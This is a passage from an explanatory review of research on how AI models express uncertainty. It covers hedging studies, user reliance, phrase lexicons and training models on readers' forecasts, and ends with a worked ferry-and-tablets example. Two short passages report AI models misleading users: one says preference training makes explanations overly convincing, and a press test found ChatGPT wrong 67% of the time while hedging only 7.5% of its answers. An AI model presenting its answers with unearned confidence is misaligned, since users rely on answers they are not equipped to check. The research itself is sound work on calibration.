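With normal explanations, users could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. Three phrases with no published ranges recovered much of this lost information. The table somewhat exaggerates the improvement because the researchers chose the cut-offs between phrases that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all possible cut-offs gave a calibration error of 0.20 and a discrimination of 0.65, which is still better than with normal wording.

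The best cut-offs differed between models. With these cut-offs, an internal confidence of 0.72 was worded as "somewhat sure" for GPT-3.5 but "sure" for the other two. Developers may therefore need to convert confidence to words differently for each model if they want the wording to lead users to the right level of trust.

Participants also had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and the least in a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. Even if a lexicon standardized what "likely" means, users could still trust a "likely" more when it comes with three paragraphs of reasoning.

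Matched wording made participants' trust better informed, but it did not change the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most of them had no specialist knowledge and couldn't improve on an answer even when they knew it was doubtful. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

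### What users do with a hedge

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Half of these answers were wrong. Two groups saw hedges on half of the answers, whether or not they were right. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems"), and the other's were impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems").

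| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, apparently because they led people to check the answers. Participants in that group reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. The group without AI answers did best, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

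A hedge can also make people reject a correct answer. Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, separately for questions the AI had answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly. The table shows how often participants were right.

| Type of hedge | AI right: no hedge | AI right: hedge | AI wrong: no hedge | AI wrong: hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
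| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

These figures suggest when a hedge is worth using. If a share *a* of the hedged answers is right, a first-person hedge changes users' accuracy by

8.4 × (1 − *a*) − 3.0 × *a* percentage points.

The result is positive only when *a* is below about 0.74. For impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.57. On an answer with a 75% chance of being right, "I'm not sure, but" would have made almost no difference to accuracy, and "It's not clear, but" would have reduced it by about five points. These thresholds are rough, because the analysis was exploratory and its margins of error were wide, but they suggest that an assistant needs a milder phrase than a general expression of doubt when its answer is probably right.

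The choice between first-person and impersonal wording matters for a lexicon because official probability words are impersonal. Only the first-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges in agreement and accuracy. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on these measures, so this is only weak evidence against impersonal words. Participants seemed to interpret them differently. Those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed the uncertainty to conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5%, compared with 41.3%), and less often to the AI's own limitations (7.4%, compared with 20.7%). "The theatre likely opened in 1887" may therefore sound as if historians disagree about the date, when the uncertainty actually comes from the assistant's unreliable recall.

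First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal hedges. A company that wants users to return therefore has the least incentive to choose the wording that most clearly helped them.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In a trivia task described in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, compared with 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and only 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact figures are unreliable. But chance alone is unlikely to explain a 28-point gap between near-synonyms.

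None of these experiments compared a defined list with free wording, and in none of them were users told what range of probabilities a phrase stood for. Steyvers and colleagues came closest in a further experiment, in which 81 people read explanations that the models had rewritten to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, instead of explanations that began with a set phrase. For GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.69 with the set phrases and 0.68 with the freer wording. For PaLM 2, it was 0.65 and 0.69. Neither style was clearly better, but the two experiments had different participants, and the set phrases had no definitions.

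The models in these studies are old, and people's expectations of AI have probably changed since 2023. Research from 2026 also goes beyond wording. That year, *When Should I Trust This?* evaluated indicators of factual reliability for chatbots, *U-Lens* addressed tools for managing uncertainty in long answers, and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* examined how the level of detail at which an assistant shows uncertainty affects how users check its answers.

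### Why people prefer varied hedges

In one small study, people strongly preferred varied hedges to a repeated formula. Liu and colleagues compared their two-stage method, which varies hedges to fit the context, with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which draws on nine fixed phrases. Three graduate students who worked with language models judged 120 examples. Each example contained a question, a description of the user (a student revising for an exam, a doctoral researcher or a professional consultant), and three answers from each method.

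| Criterion | Judgements in favour of varied hedges |
|---|---|
| Variety | 98% |
| Naturalness | 98% |
| Helpfulness | 95% |
| Fit with the context | 96% |

The first criterion rewarded variety itself. Judges were instructed to mark down repeated hedge phrases, so a fixed list was bound to lose on it. They also saw three answers to the same question side by side, which made repetition more obvious than it would be to a user, who normally sees one answer at a time.

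The fixed-phrase model also had faults that a fixed vocabulary can avoid. When asked who produced the film *Compliance*, it replied in one sample, "It is very likely that I do not have enough information". The varied version named a possible producer and added "I wouldn't stake much on that". Most people would prefer the second answer, but the first is bad because it applies a probability word to the model's own ignorance, not because "very likely" comes from a list.

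The "helpfulness" criterion came closest to measuring understanding, since it concerned whether the wording would help users decide how far to rely on an answer. But the judges only said which set of answers seemed more helpful, not how probable they thought each answer was, so the researchers couldn't check whether varied hedges gave the judges a more accurate idea of the model's confidence. Readers can like a style that doesn't inform them. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models produce overly convincing explanations partly because developers train them on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long and detailed answers.

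*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* argues more broadly that an assistant must partly imitate how people talk if it is to communicate uncertainty in an intuitive and trustworthy way. Listeners protect themselves from false information by judging how reliable the speaker is and how plausible the claim sounds. This works poorly with a chatbot, because users can't see how it reached its answer and often ask about things they know little about. Familiar signs of doubt would help them judge whether to trust the answer.

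Expressing doubt as people do can also preserve trust. The paper cites research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while trust in speakers who had hedged held up better. Current assistants seldom express such doubt. In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its answers.

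People also hedge for reasons that an assistant shouldn't copy. According to the same paper, they hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, want to be polite or hope to avoid blame. An assistant that imitated these habits might sound less certain to a manager than to a trainee about the same answer. A developer could instead have the assistant copy the grammar and tone of human hedges but let only the probability determine their strength. A fixed list of phrases would allow this, but it would still become repetitive in a long conversation.

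### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's text as calibrated if people who read it make calibrated forecasts. Wording is therefore judged by the forecasts it leads readers to make, without defining the words in advance.

Their training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to express doubt at all:

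1. The researchers take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. The model writes many paragraphs in response to the same request.
3. A stronger model summarises them in one paragraph and bases its statements of confidence on how often each claim appears. For example, if 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% another, the summary names both but expresses much more confidence in the first.
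4. The original model trains on these summaries.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes a paragraph, and an artificial reader uses it to answer the trivia question. One program lists the possible answers in the paragraph, and another assigns a probability to each. If the reader gives the correct answer a probability of *q*, the model's reward is

log *q*,

minus penalties that keep the probabilities adding up to 1 and stop the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

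Suppose only two answers are possible, and the one that the model favours has a 75% chance of being right. If the reader gives that answer a probability of *q*, the average reward is

0.75 × log *q* + 0.25 × log(1 − *q*).

For claims that are true 75% of the time, the reader's average log score is −0.56 with a forecast of 75%, −0.69 with 50% and −0.79 with 95%. A forecast of 75% gives the highest average. If "almost certainly" makes the reader forecast 95%, training on this score pushes the model towards a weaker phrase.

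Band and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of a version trained only to be accurate, and their answers were right at least as often. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions with simulated readers. It also carried over to biographies of 500 people, although the model had not trained on biographies. The method works on paragraphs that make several claims, unlike most methods for matching words to confidence.

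Many of the model's expressions of doubt were percentages, such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", so the results are weaker evidence about probability words than about numbers. Although the method used no lexicon, the researchers needed something like one to score verbal hedges in the biographies, so they gave the scoring model a short table of phrases and the probabilities that people had assigned to them in an earlier study.

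### A ferry and two tablets

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant when the last ferry leaves and whether two kinds of tablet are safe to take together. The assistant thinks that the ferry leaves at 9.30 pm and that the tablets are safe together, and each answer has a 75% chance of being right. The assistant might express these answers as follows under ICD 203 and under five alternatives.

| Method | Ferry | Tablets |
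|---|---|---|
| Fixed list alone | It likely leaves at 9.30 pm. | They are likely safe together. |
| Number beside the word | It likely (75%) leaves at 9.30 pm. | They are likely (75%) safe together. |
| Several synonyms for one band | It probably leaves at 9.30 pm. | I'm fairly confident they are safe together. |
| Mapping fitted to the user | It very likely leaves at 9.30 pm, if this user takes "very likely" to mean 75%. | They are very likely safe together, for the same user. |
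| Definition on request | It likely leaves at 9.30 pm, with the range 55–80% one tap away. | They are likely safe together, with the same range one tap away. |
| Training on readers' forecasts | I estimate a 75% chance that it leaves at 9.30 pm, but it may be 8.30 pm. | I estimate a 75% chance that they are safe together, but one may weaken the other. |

The fixed list gives both answers the same word, which correctly indicates that they are equally probable. A mistake about the tablets would be more dangerous, and with the fixed list, as with all the alternatives, the assistant needs a separate sentence to convey that, such as advice to ask a pharmacist.

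A number beside the word preserves the most information. The traveller can see, without a table, that both answers have a one-in-four chance of being wrong. But numbers clutter a long reply and may look more exact than they are. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* notes that people treat multiples of five as approximations, so "75%" is better than "77%" for a rough estimate. It also cites evidence that speakers prefer numbers more strongly when the consequences are serious. An assistant that imitated people might therefore use a word for the ferry and a number for the tablets. Some readers are uncomfortable with percentages and may find "about three times in four" easier.

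Using several synonyms for one band makes the prose more natural but hides that the two answers are equally probable. The traveller can't know that "probably" and "fairly confident" mean the same thing, and may rely on one more than the other. Liu and colleagues grouped hedges into five-point bands, using the average probability that people assigned to each phrase, and gave the rewriting model 20 phrases chosen at random from the relevant band. But readers differ by far more than five points about what a phrase means. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation for "likely" was 13 points. With that much variation, only about 15% of readers would place a phrase within a five-point band centred on its average.

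The assistant could correct for some of these differences by asking the traveller what a few words mean to them and choosing its wording accordingly. This keeps ordinary language, but the same word would then stand for different probabilities with different users. If the traveller forwards the message to a companion who takes "very likely" to mean 90%, the companion will be too confident in both answers. Wording fitted to a user on one subject may also fail on another, since the same person can read a word differently for a common event and a rare one. Band and colleagues suggest tailoring words to groups of users instead, which would require less information about each person but would fit individuals less well.

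Offering a definition on request keeps the shared meaning without cluttering the prose. But many people won't open it, as with the tooltips in Wintle and colleagues' experiment. The traveller might tap the uncertainty word in the advice about the tablets but not in the advice about the ferry, and so learn the definition only where the risk already seemed serious.

Training on readers' forecasts could produce the most useful answer about the ferry, because the alternative time tells the traveller when to arrive to be safe. A paragraph can convey how likely each of several possibilities is, while a single probability word describes only one. But there would be no published definition, so outsiders couldn't easily check what a phrase is supposed to mean. The wording also depends on the reader used in training. Band and colleagues told the readers in their tests to ignore their own knowledge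 of the answers, but a real traveller may already believe that most tablets are safe together, or fear side effects. To correct for such beliefs, a developer would need readers who share them.
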